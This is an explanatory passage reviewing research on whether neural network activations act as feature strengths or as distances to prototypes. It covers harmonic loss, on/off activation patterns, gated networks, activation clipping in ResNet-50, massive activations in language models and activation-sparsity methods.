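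One test of harmonic loss used MNIST and a network with no hidden layer, so the distances were between images. The network classified 92.49% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.50% when trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Its weights looked like digits, and most of those for the pixels around the edge were almost exactly zero. The cross-entropy weights were much harder to interpret.

This is mild evidence that ordinary training does not make the last layer store recognisable prototypes. If it did, changing the loss should have made less difference. The evidence is only mild because adding the same image to all ten of the ordinary network's weight vectors changes no prediction, so a shared image could be hiding digit-like patterns.

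Baek and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial tasks, including addition modulo 31, in which the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. A simple network trained with harmonic loss arranged its internal representations of the numbers in a circle in almost every run, while the standard network often failed to. The harmonic networks also showed less "grokking", a long delay between fitting the training examples and succeeding on new ones.

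For a more realistic test, they trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 with each loss. After 10,000 steps, the loss on held-out text was 3.146 for the harmonic model and 3.159 for the standard one, where lower is better. This shows that a language model can learn about equally well when its final choice depends on closeness. The small gap isn't good evidence that distances are better, because they used a learning rate ten times as high for the harmonic model.

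Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, tried many other kinds of distance. They changed only the last layer of each network, and tested three families of language model as well as four types of image network on five image collections. Cosine distance was the most reliable choice overall, and straight-line distance was rarely the best. Cross-entropy remained a strong competitor on TinyImageNet, the hardest image collection. None of the losses gave a satisfactory balance on the language model Qwen.

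Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the activations and the class's vector. That cosine is the ordinary weighted sum divided by the lengths of both vectors, so the class with the smallest cosine distance also has the largest normalised weighted sum. Cosine distance, the most successful distance in the study, could therefore about as easily be called a strength.

The Mahalanobis distance, on which Oursland built his theory, did less well. It often produced tight, well-separated clusters, but it took the most computation and sometimes made training less stable on the hardest collections. These results suggest that forcing a network to use the full distance isn't an easy way to improve it, but they don't refute Oursland's derivation, which concerns single components in a hidden layer.

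### A sparse autoencoder without a decoder

Oursland also used the distance reading to design a network that learns without labels. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* describes a layer of 64 ReLU units and treats their outputs as distances, so zero means a strong match. The training loss falls when at least one output is close to zero. Two penalties discourage units from giving a constant output and from duplicating one another. Unlike a standard sparse autoencoder, the network has no decoder to rebuild the input.

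Without the penalties, all 64 units died. The penalty on constant outputs kept every unit alive but left many nearly identical, and adding the penalty on duplication fixed that. Oursland then trained a simple classifier on the units' outputs. It recognised 93.4% of MNIST test images, compared with 90.3% for a standard sparse autoencoder of the same width. The standard autoencoder was a weak baseline, since Oursland gives a figure of about 92% for a similar classifier working directly on the pixels.

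The new network can evidently learn useful features, but it is less clear that they are small distances. A typical image turns on about 17 of the 64 units. If zero means a strong match, the image perfectly matches the other 47 or so. Yet the paper explains the low number of active units by saying that each image falls in the territory of only a few. This is the strength reading, in which active units signal a match.

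The paper's own measurements show the same problem. It reports an entropy of 3.85 for how widely the network spreads responsibility for an image among the units, which is the value an equal split among 47 units would give. The units that are off therefore seem to share nearly all the responsibility, but they learn nothing from that image because a ReLU unit that is off has no gradient.

The weights of the trained units look like digits, each with a region of one sign surrounded by the opposite sign. The paper doesn't specify whether the digit's weights are positive or negative. If a unit's weights are positive along the strokes of a 3, a 3 will tend to turn the unit on, as expected under the strength reading. If they are negative, a 3 will tend to turn it off, as expected under the distance reading.

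### The same hidden layer under either rule

The constraints in the February 2025 experiment apply only to the ten outputs and don't determine what the 128 hidden units represent. One can convert the trained ReLU baseline into a ReLU2 or ReLU2-Neg network without changing its hidden layer or any of its predictions.

You can make a ReLU2 network by adding the same constant c to every weight in the last layer. This raises all ten logits by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. If c is large enough, none of the weights is negative. The hidden activations aren't negative either, so all the logits are at least zero and the second ReLU has no effect. Subtracting each original weight from c instead makes a ReLU2-Neg network.

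For example, suppose two hidden units have activations of 3 and 1, and c is 2.

| Network | Weights for class A | Weights for class B | Output for A | Output for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, −2 | −1, 1 | 1 | −2 | A, the larger |
| ReLU2 | 3, 0 | 1, 3 | 9 | 6 | A, the larger |
| ReLU2-Neg | 1, 4 | 3, 1 | 7 | 10 | A, the smaller |

Class A wins by 3 every time. The same conversion works for Abs, because a second Abs has no effect on non-negative sums.

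So weights that would give ReLU2 an accuracy of 96.62% exist, but training usually failed to find them. The differences in Oursland's table measure how easily gradient descent learns under each constraint. They may be useful to someone designing a last layer. But an ordinary network has no such constraint, so ReLU2-Neg's success doesn't show that its hidden units treat small activations as matches, and Abs2's success doesn't show that they treat large ones that way.

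## Keeping only which units are on

The strength and distance readings disagree about what the size of a unit's activation means. If a classifier worked equally well using only which units are on, this disagreement would matter much less.

The claim that the on/off pattern is enough could mean that a new classifier trained on the patterns does well, that the network's own later layers would still work if they received only the pattern, or that the trained network uses nothing else. Most of the evidence concerns new classifiers, which can do well on the patterns even when the network's own later layers would not.

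### Patterns and regions

In *Exploiting Space Folding by Neural Networks*, Lewandowski, Pisoni and colleagues (2026) record an input's pattern by writing a 1 for each hidden unit with a positive activation and a 0 for every other hidden unit. Inputs that share a pattern form a region. Within a region, each ReLU unit either passes on its pre-activation for every input or outputs zero for every input, so each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the input's components plus a constant. The logits still vary between inputs in the same region.

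This example uses the two units from the Mahalanobis example, with ReLU in place of Abs. The first unit has weights (3, 4) and bias −10, and the second has weights (−1.6, 1.2) and bias 2. The first unit's activation is the logit for class A, and the second unit's activation is the logit for class B.

| Input | Pre-activations | Pattern | Logits for A and B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4, 1.2 | 1, 1 | 4, 1.2 | A |
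| (0, 3) | 2, 5.6 | 1, 1 | 2, 5.6 | B |
| (4, 2) | 10, −2 | 1, 0 | 10, 0 | A |
| (0, 0) | −10, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | B |

The inputs (2, 2) and (0, 3) have the same pattern but belong to different classes, because the decision boundary runs through their region. If the last layer received the pattern in place of the activations, both logits would be 1 for both inputs.

Suppose a second layer has a single unit that subtracts the second activation from the first. Its pre-activation is 2.8 for (2, 2) and −3.6 for (0, 3), so it is on for class A and off for class B. The second layer's on/off pattern separates the two inputs, but only because it depends on the difference between the first layer's values. A late layer's pattern can therefore reveal the class even in a network that relies heavily on activation values in earlier layers.

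### Training a new classifier on the patterns

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, studied a large image classifier with five convolutional layers, which apply the same units at many positions in the image, followed by two fully connected layers. They took the activations from one layer at a time, replaced every positive value with 1, and trained a new linear classifier on the result. This classifier had to recognise 20 kinds of object in about 10,000 photographs, half of them used for training. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the photographs containing each object above the others, with 100 for a perfect ranking.

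| Layer | Values kept | Only on/off kept |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| Convolutional 2 | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| Convolutional 3 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| Convolutional 4 | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| Convolutional 5 | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| Fully connected 6 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| Fully connected 7 | 74.1 | 73.7 |

Agrawal and colleagues called the loss negligible. That is fair for the last two layers, where the loss is about the size of the reported error margins, but the fifth layer's score falls by almost 5 points and the first layer's by nearly a third.

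The first layer may lose more than the last two because the later layers have already turned differences in value into differences in which units are on, as the second layer did in the small example. This is more likely than an explanation based on the share of positive responses. In the first layer, 87.5% of responses are positive, so most of its pattern is the same for every image. But the patterns in the last two layers are not much more varied, since only 16% to 22% of their responses are positive, and those layers lose almost nothing.

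Agrawal and colleagues also tested object detection, which requires finding where an object is. Keeping only which units were on in the fifth layer, and discarding their values, lowered the score from 47.6 to 45.7. Keeping each feature's largest value but discarding its position lowered the score to 25.4. For this task, a feature's position mattered far more than the size of its activation.

They coded each unit as 1 if its activation was above zero and as 0 otherwise. Trying several cutoffs would have given more evidence about the two readings. If large activations signal features, a high cutoff should preserve the class well, but if the important differences lie close to the threshold, raising the cutoff should quickly lose them. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that zero is the most informative cutoff for ReLU because other cutoffs produce no more regions. However, their proof is informal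 and counts regions without considering how well they match the classes. For a unit that is on for nearly every image, a higher cutoff could easily separate the classes better.

In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) compared the on/off pattern of the whole network to a hash code, a label that computers use to look items up quickly. To measure how often images share a pattern, they used the redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n, where n is the number of images and m is the number of regions containing them. Ten images in nine regions give a ratio of 0.1. In trained networks of ordinary size, the ratio was close to zero, which agrees with Balestriero and colleagues' finding that regions rarely contain more than one image.

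Unique patterns alone are weak evidence that a pattern reveals the class. On MNIST, even an untrained network gave almost every image its own pattern, but simple classifiers did poorly on those patterns. After training, images of the same digit had similar patterns. He and colleagues showed this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the stored images with the most similar patterns. Using patterns from five deep convolutional networks, it recognised between 98.59% and 99.49% of MNIST digits. K-means, a method that sorts the patterns into clusters without seeing the labels, matched the digits at least 98.31% of the time for four of the networks, but only 69.87% for the fifth. (The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are for training or test images.)

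He and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer, which are closer to Oursland's. As they widened the layer from 3 to 100 units, the accuracy of nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers on the patterns rose above 90%. Oursland's networks with 128 units got about 96% of test images right, so most of the information needed to classify MNIST seems to be in the pattern of a single layer. However, "above 90%" is too imprecise to show how much the units' values add.

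The CIFAR-10 networks had five hidden layers. Their patterns classified images with around 50% accuracy, similar to the networks themselves. The first layer's pattern was almost always unique but classified images relatively poorly. The last hidden layer's pattern did about as well as the whole network's pattern, which again fits the idea that later layers convert values into patterns.

Lewandowski and colleagues give a different kind of evidence that training organises the patterns. They follow a straight line from one image to another and record which units switch on or off. If the patterns along the way are 000, 111 and 001, there are 5 switches in total, but no pattern differs from the first in more than 3 units. Their folding measure is then 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A value above zero means some units switched and then switched back.

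In a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, typical folding rose with accuracy. In well-trained networks, it was higher between images of the same class than between those of different classes. The paper doesn't test whether the patterns are enough to classify images. Its measure is also uninformative for Oursland's networks, which have a single hidden layer, because a straight line crosses each flat threshold at most once, so folding is always zero.

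### Giving the pattern to the original layers

A new classifier can be trained to have weights that suit a list of zeros and ones, but the original last layer learned its weights from activations of many sizes. To test that layer fairly, one could replace every positive activation with that unit's average positive activation and keep all the weights unchanged. In the small example, the averages over the four inputs are about 5.3 for the first unit and 2.9 for the second. With these values, the pattern (1, 1) always gives class A, so the network still classifies (2, 2) correctly but gets (0, 3) wrong. Readjusting the output biases afterwards would show whether any lost accuracy came from a simple shift in the logits.

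The closest result comes from Oursland's 1% cap, which makes the hidden units nearly binary and lowered the ReLU networks' accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The cap doesn't change which units are on, so these networks can't have been relying on that alone, though the output biases probably account for part of the drop.

Abs networks are an even clearer counterexample. An Abs unit's output doesn't show which side of the threshold the input is on, and replacing its positive outputs with 1 would make it output 1 for practically every image. Yet Oursland's Abs networks, which rely entirely on the output values, did about as well as his ReLU networks on test images. A network can therefore classify digits well without the on/off pattern, though the pattern may be enough for some networks.

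### Fixing the gates and retraining the weights

One can also write ReLU(z) as z times a gate, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, used this to study the gates and the weights separately. In a network without biases, each output is a sum over paths, where a path runs from one input through one unit in every layer. A path contributes the input's value times all the weights along it if its gates are all 1. For example, an input of 3 that passes through weights of 2 and 0.5 adds 3 to the output if the unit between them is on, and nothing if it is off.

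In a network without biases, the gates don't record the scale of an input. Lakshminarayanan and Singh point out in *Deep Gated Networks* (2020) that an input x and its double, 2x, open exactly the same gates in such a network, although the outputs for 2x are twice those for x. This doesn't affect the prediction if the largest output decides the class, because doubling every output leaves the same one largest.

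Lakshminarayanan and Singh paired two networks with the same architecture. The feature network determined which gates were open. The value network computed its own weighted sums and multiplied them by the feature network's gates. In the most important version, they used a frozen copy of a trained ReLU network as the feature network, gave the value network new random weights, and trained only the value network. For comparison, they did the same with a frozen feature network whose weights were random.

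The table shows test accuracy in per cent. SGD and Adam are two training methods, and "pooled" means the network averages its features over the whole image before classifying it.

| Images and network | Training | Random gates | Learned gates | Ordinary ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | SGD | 95.85 | 97.10 | 97.85 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Adam | 96.02 | 97.82 | 98.14 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | SGD | 58.92 | 63.06 | 67.02 |
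| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Adam | 64.86 | 71.40 | 72.43 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, pooled | SGD | 67.36 | 78.52 | 78.90 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, pooled | Adam | 67.09 | 79.68 | 80.32 |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that the gates store almost all the information a ReLU network learns. The last row fits this well, since learned gates recover about 95% of the difference between random gates and an ordinary network. In the third row they recover only about half. MNIST is a poor test because random gates already reach 96%. (The figures average the best test accuracy of each run, so they are all slightly optimistic.)

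The gates also keep improving during training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained a pooled network for 60 epochs and copied its gates at different stages. The retrained value network reached about 72% with the gates from epoch 10 and 79.43% with those from epoch 60. Learning the gates seems to matter less in networks with only one hidden layer. Lakshminarayanan and Singh mention that Fiat and colleagues had found that such a ReLU network only marginally outperformed one with random gates.

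These experiments discard the size of the original activations, which is a strength on one reading and a distance on the other. The feature network's signal to the value network shows whether an image is past a unit's threshold but not how far past. In the best cases, accuracy hardly falls.

But the value network replaces the discarded activation values with new ones. Pixel values still pass through the open gates, and the retrained weights combine them into new weighted sums, which can be negative even where a gate is open. The frozen feature network also uses its original activations to compute the gates in its deeper layers. So the result shows that a network can replace its activation values by retraining, but not that it can work without any.

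In *Deep Gated Networks*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh also tried the reverse, freezing random weights in the value network and training only the gates. This network reached 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 71% for an ordinary ReLU network with the same architecture and 39% for one with no gating. Learning the gates alone therefore helps a great deal, but the weights still account for a substantial part of the accuracy.

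### Satkiewicz's implicit linear model

Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the Black Box*, took up the idea that the gates are fundamental. Once the gates are fixed, a ReLU network is linear, and different images use different selections of the same paths. Satkiewicz suggests that each image's selection of paths becomes stable early in training, and that the actual gates stay correlated with it afterward. If so, the network would behave roughly like a linear model whose inputs are the selected paths, with some noise from gates that happen to be open or closed.

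On this hypothesis, the stable paths pass through units with large pre-activations. To pick them out, Satkiewicz changes how one calculates the gradient, which describes how much each pixel would raise a class's logit. The usual calculation works backwards from the logit and multiplies by 1 or 0 at each ReLU. Satkiewicz leaves the network's forward calculation unchanged but replaces these gates in the backward one with

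1/(1 + e^(−z/0.3)).

| Pre-activation z | Ordinary gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 |

The result is an image-sized set of numbers called an excitation pullback. It depends on more than the on/off pattern, because the soft gates give different values for inputs of 0.1 and 1, though nearly the same value for 1 and 5.

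This approach is closer to the strength reading than to Oursland's view. Satkiewicz treats barely active units as noisy and reduces their influence, whereas Oursland expects the most important features to lie near the thresholds. Still, the soft gates treat any unit well above its threshold as "on", so the largest activations get no special role.

The evidence is visual. Satkiewicz took three image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on random images of things such as churches and golf balls. He changed each image in ten small steps along the excitation pullback for a chosen class. Recognisable features of that class appeared, and they tended to be similar across the three networks. Ordinary gradients produced barely discernible changes. The method also worked with values between about 0.15 and 0.5 in place of 0.3, although good images were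 harder to obtain with newer weights for one of the networks.

The images suggest that the method is useful for explaining predictions, but they are only indirect evidence for an implicit linear model. Soft gates blend the gradients of neighbouring regions, and this smoothing alone could make the images clearer. A more direct test would use the soft gates in the forward calculation too and measure how often the predictions stayed the same, but the paper does not report one. It also does not report tracking the gates through training to see whether a stable selection of paths emerges early.

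### Sparse autoencoders with binary features

A similar question applies to sparse autoencoders, whose features normally have both an on/off state and a size. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, observe that many features are only interpretable when strongly active, so they trained versions in which every feature is either 0 or 1. They did the same with transcoders, which learn to imitate part of a network's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

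The binary features were significantly easier to interpret and more likely to have a single meaning, but they reconstructed the original activations less accurately, so the values that Quirke and colleagues removed contained information about those activations, even if people couldn't easily interpret it. Binary training also produced more features that were on extremely often and had no clear meaning. When Quirke and colleagues adjusted the interpretability scores for how often features were active, the ordinary versions scored slightly higher. The case for binary features is therefore mixed even on interpretability, the reason for introducing them.

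Binary features are also awkward to use with methods designed for the strength reading. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates its features with a procedure that requires each feature's activation strength. Since its features are only 0 or 1, the paper estimates a substitute magnitude from their "burstiness". It also argues that, with ordinary magnitudes, choosing the largest activations can keep selecting the same few features whatever the input, because different features can have very different scales.

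## Removing the largest or the smallest activations

Deleting small activations should do little harm to a network that relies on large ones, but should ruin one that relies on small ones. Researchers have removed the largest or the smallest activations in image classifiers and language models far larger than Oursland's MNIST networks. Most were trying to detect unfamiliar images or make a model run faster, but they usually measured accuracy before and after the removal.

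The prediction about small activations is weaker than it looks, because setting a small activation to zero keeps it small. Suppose a unit measures distance from the digit 3, so it outputs about 0.2 for a 3 and about 5 for other digits. Setting the 0.2 to zero turns a near match into a perfect one, and the next layer can still distinguish an output of 0 from one of 5. Erasing the signal would require replacing the 0.2 with 5, the unit's usual value. Zeroing small activations therefore tests whether the differences among them matter, but not whether being small carries meaning.

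Zeroing a large activation is a much bigger change than zeroing a small one. It makes a strong feature look absent if activations measure strength, or a distant input look like a match if they measure distance. Both readings therefore predict more damage from removing large activations, and the results can distinguish the readings only if the two removals are of comparable size.

### Capping large activations in an image classifier

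Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, wanted to detect images unlike anything in a classifier's training data. They had noticed that such images produce unusually large activations in a few units of the penultimate layer, which feeds the logits, and that these activations make the classifier overconfident. They therefore replaced every activation h in that layer with min(h, c), which caps it at c.

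This resembles Oursland's clipping, but here c is a percentile of the activations that familiar images produce, so the share of activations above the cap is known. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

| Cap | Value of c | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.08 |
| 99th percentile | 2.25 | 75.12 |
| 95th percentile | 1.50 | 74.76 |
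| 90th percentile | 1.00 | 73.75 |
| 80th percentile | 0.72 | 71.93 |
| 65th percentile | 0.50 | 67.14 |
| 10th percentile | 0.06 | 1.22 |

The 90th percentile worked best for detection. With the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted fell from 58.41% to 31.43%.

Flattening the top 5% of activations lowers accuracy by a third of a percentage point, so their exact sizes matter little. Flattening the top 35% lowers accuracy by 8 points. Like Oursland's clipping, flattening doesn't test what happens when large activations are removed.

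In the last row, about 90% of the activations have the same value, and the classifier does little better than guessing. This row also shows that the on/off pattern is almost useless in this layer, because at least 90% of the activations are above zero to begin with. Each activation is an average over 49 positions in the image, so it is positive if the unit is on at any of them. A small average doesn't mean that the image lies near a threshold. For example, a unit that outputs 4.9 at one position and zero at the other 48 has an average of 0.1.

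Unfamiliar images should be far from any learned prototype, so the distance reading can explain their large activations. These activations don't establish that reading, though, because a ReLU unit's output grows without limit on its active side whatever the unit represents. Sun and colleagues trace much of the effect to batch normalization, which uses averages and standard deviations from the training images. When they recalculated these from unfamiliar images, the activations looked ordinary. Batch normalization can't be the whole explanation, because capping activations also improved detection in networks with two other kinds of normalization.

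### Removing small activations in an image classifier

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had the same goal but removed the smallest activations instead of the largest. For each image, their method, ASH, sets the lowest of the penultimate layer's 2,048 activations to zero. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 76.01% with 65% of them removed, and to 74.98% with 90% removed. With 99% removed, leaving about 20, the network still classified 64.98% of the images correctly.

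The values of the remaining activations also mattered surprisingly little. When Djurisic and colleagues removed the lowest 65% and set all the others to a single positive value, chosen to keep the total the same, accuracy was 74.12%. When they removed 80% and gave each remaining activation a random value between 0 and 10, accuracy was 73.57%.

In this layer, then, most of the information about the class lies in which units are among the most active. ASH tries many cutoffs, whereas Agrawal and colleagues tried only zero. When Djurisic and colleagues binarized the activations without removing any, all the activations became the same and the classifier failed completely. The binary version worked best with 80% to 90% of activations removed. This supports the view that networks decide by how strongly units fire, rather than the view that the important differences lie close to zero.

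The support is limited, because identifying the most active units also identifies the least active ones. If 90% of units are low for every image, each low unit provides little evidence for any particular class. This weakens one possible defense of the distance reading, which is that the next layer uses the low units.

Removing activations does much more harm in earlier layers. The next table shows what happened when Djurisic and colleagues removed 90% of the values at the end of each of ResNet-50's four main blocks, just before the ReLU.

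| Where the cut was made | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No cut | 76.13 |
| Block 1 | 28.57 |
| Block 2 | 62.78 |
| Block 3 | 75.36 |
| Block 4 (survivors also enlarged) | 75.83 |

The ReLU would have set the negative values to zero anyway, so the cut only removes the smaller positive ones. It is equivalent to z·1[z > t], the change proposed earlier to separate thresholds from values in Oursland's networks, except that t varies by image.

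Block 1 depends on many of the activations that the cut removes. Agrawal and colleagues also found that keeping only the on/off pattern did the most damage in the first layer. The Block 1 result is closer to what Oursland would expect, but a 90% cut removes moderate activations as well as those near the threshold.

### Equal counts and equal changes

The share of activations removed is a poor measure of how much the removal changes the network. Suppose a layer has one activation of 8 and 64 activations of 1, and the next layer's weights are independent random numbers with an average of zero. The typical change in one of the next layer's sums is then proportional to the square root of the sum of the removed activations' squares. That sum of squares is 64 whether we remove the 8 or all 64 ones, so both removals typically change the next layer's sums by the same amount.

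The percentiles listed in ReAct allow a rough comparison of this kind for ResNet-50. If activations are evenly spread between those percentiles and the largest is about 4, the lowest 90% account for about 36% of the sum of squared activations. Capping at the 90th percentile reduces the top tenth by amounts whose squares add up to about 17% of that sum.

| Cut | Squared change (% of total) | Accuracy lost (points) |
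|---|---|---|
| Lowest 90% set to zero (ASH) | 36 | 1.15 |
| Highest 10% capped (ReAct) | 17 | 1.33 |

The change at the large end was smaller but did slightly more damage. If the largest activation is 6 instead of 4, the squared changes become 31% and 25%, which leaves the order the same. This is some evidence that the penultimate layer depends more on large activations, although real weights aren't random and the two papers report different baselines for what should be much the same network. (Djurisic and colleagues start ReAct from 76.13% as well, which would make the loss from capping 2.38 points.)

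### Massive activations in language models

A language model is also a classifier. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a logit to every token that could come next. The usual measure of its errors is perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

For each token, the model keeps a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers to which every layer adds its results. Researchers also call these numbers activations, but they are running totals and can be negative. They don't come directly from an activation function such as ReLU, so a value near zero isn't necessarily near a unit's threshold.

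Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations are far larger than the rest. (This is Mingjie Sun, not Yiyou Sun, the first author of ReAct.) In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is around 2,600, while the median size is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations for a short text are this large. They always occur at the same two positions in a token's list of activations, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break.

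Sun and colleagues changed these values in the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the model as usual. Setting them to zero made LLaMA2-7B's perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average over 100 other texts left accuracy at 68.94%.

The second result changes how to interpret the first, because fixing a value at its average can distinguish a constant the model needs from a feature detector, and zeroing it can't. Suppose a later layer computes f + m − 1,000, where f depends on the text and m is always 1,000. Setting m to zero shifts the result by 1,000 and could wreck the model, but fixing m at 1,000 changes nothing, since m carries no information about the text.

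Averaging removes only the variation in a massive activation's size, since the researchers replaced these values where they occurred and left the other tokens unchanged. The massive values therefore still mark certain tokens as special. The result does rule out the possibility that their exact sizes convey much about a particular text.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on more models and included the special marker that normally opens a text. These are some of the resulting perplexities on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

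| Model | Unchanged | Massive values set to zero | Massive values fixed at average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Fixing the values is harmless in every row, but zeroing them is disastrous in some. Even within the Gemma 3 family, zeroing raised the perplexity of the 4-billion-parameter model from 6.88 to 172.25, but that of the 12-billion-parameter model only from 5.49 to 5.52. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models zeroing would harm.

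### What normalization does to the comparison

Zeroing a massive activation also changes the other values the next layer receives. Before most calculations, a language model normalizes each token's hidden state. Llama does this by dividing it by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared value). If the hidden state is (100, 1, 1, 1), the root mean square is about 50, so the layer receives roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). If the 100 becomes zero, the root mean square drops to 0.87 and the layer receives (0, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15). Zeroing one value has made the other three inputs almost 60 times larger.

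Some of the damage from zeroing may therefore come from inflating small values rather than from losing the large one. Sun and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of median-sized activations and found no drop in performance, but this changed each value by only about 0.2 instead of hundreds or thousands. A better control would move the hidden state equally far in another direction and keep its root mean square the same.

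*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which studies Llama and Qwen models, explains how this normalization turns tokens with massive activations into sparse, nearly constant vectors. Those tokens then become "attention sinks", which receive a large share of the model's attention almost regardless of the text. Attention is the step in which a model mixes information from earlier tokens. According to Sun and colleagues, attending to a sink adds nearly the same numbers to every other token, much like a bias.

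They tested this account by training a small GPT-2 model with extra learned biases in its attention. It performed as well as the standard version but had no massive activations. This is good evidence that the large values substitute for a missing bias. They found similar constants in some image models, where zeroing the massive values also hurt accuracy but setting them to their average did not.

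*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) sets the three dimensions with the largest activations to zero or to their median in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and the loss rises in all three models. But it does this after every layer and throughout the hidden state, so it also overwrites ordinary values in those dimensions. It uses only eight texts.

Massive activations are a reason not to judge an activation's importance by its size. They are the largest numbers in the hidden state, and removing them can make the model fail, but their values hardly depend on the text. They don't support the distance reading either, because a constant can't measure how far different texts are from a prototype.

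### Removing small activations in language models

Developers remove small activations to make language models faster. When an activation is zero, the computer can skip loading the weights that would multiply it. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) apply this method to the inputs of every weight matrix in the model's attention and feedforward layers. Their version, TEAL, sets an input x to zero if |x| is below a cutoff, which they estimate from generic text. The cutoffs vary between matrices to keep the total error low.

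They also derive how much such a cut should change a matrix's output. If inputs and weights are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, and the inputs have standard deviation σ, the typical change as a share of the output is

√[p − 2(t/σ)·φ(t/σ)],

where p is the share removed, t is the cutoff and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For p = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.674σ and the curve's height there is 0.318, so the change is √(0.5 − 0.429), or about 27%. The table sets these calculated changes beside the measured results for two Llama-3 models. Accuracy is an average over six tests.

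| Inputs removed | Calculated change (%) | Perplexity, 8B | Perplexity, 70B | Accuracy, 8B (%) | Accuracy, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.87 | 2.93 | 68.07 | 80.41 |
| 25% | 9 | 5.94 | 3.02 | 67.73 | 80.22 |
| 40% | 19 | 6.21 | 3.52 | 66.21 | 79.29 |
| 50% | 27 | 6.67 | 4.30 | 63.42 | 78.26 |
| 65% | 41 | 9.06 | 6.29 | 52.59 | 73.07 |

By the same formula, removing only the largest 0.8% of inputs would also change the output by about 27%. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs, the fair comparison is therefore between removing the smallest 2,048 and removing the largest 33. Liu and colleagues had no reason to remove the largest inputs, so their results can't show which group matters more when removing either one changes the output by the same amount.

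TEAL's results show that the small activations contain something useful. With half removed, the 8B model's score fell from 82.20% to 78.44% on a test of choosing plausible endings, but from 49.81% to 38.06% on grade-school maths problems. Errors may build up over the steps of a maths answer. Removing 90% raises perplexity above 400,000, whereas ASH removed 90% in a single late layer of ResNet-50 and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. TEAL removes activations in every layer, so the errors accumulate.

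The perplexities also make the method look slightly better than it is, because Liu and colleagues removed activations only in the second half of each text. Extending the removal to all but the first few tokens made little difference, but including those tokens did much more damage, which they attribute to attention sinks.

### Small outputs without ReLU

An activation in these models can be small even when the unit's input is far from its threshold. The feedforward layers in Llama use SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU defined as z/(1 + e^(−z)). It gives about −0.03 for both z = −0.07 and z = −5, although the first is close to the threshold and the second is far below it. The layer then multiplies this result by another weighted sum, so a strongly active unit can still have a small output if the other sum is near zero.

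Liu and colleagues report that replacing SiLU with ReLU in a trained model, without further training, makes the model useless. CATS, an earlier method they use for comparison, removes small outputs of either sign but keeps larger negative ones, and it works tolerably when it removes a modest share of outputs. In these models, an output's distance from zero therefore seems to be a better guide to whether it can be removed than which side of the threshold it is on.

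An activation's size is still an imperfect guide to its effect, which also depends on the weights that multiply it. An activation of 0.1 feeding weights with a combined length of 50 changes the output by 5, while an activation of 2 feeding weights of length 1 changes it by 2. *WiSparse* (2026) names this mismatch as a weakness of methods like TEAL. It ranks activations by a score that includes the weights, and claims better accuracy than earlier training-free methods when half the activations are removed. *ActTail* (2026) criticizes how most methods divide the cuts among layers, which again suggests that no single cutoff separates useful activations from useless ones.

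In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) examined feedforward layers across several model families and found that larger models tolerate the removal of more small activations. This may mean that larger models have more redundancy, or that their small activations matter less. Setting these activations to zero can't distinguish the two explanations, and it preserves the information that the removed values were small.

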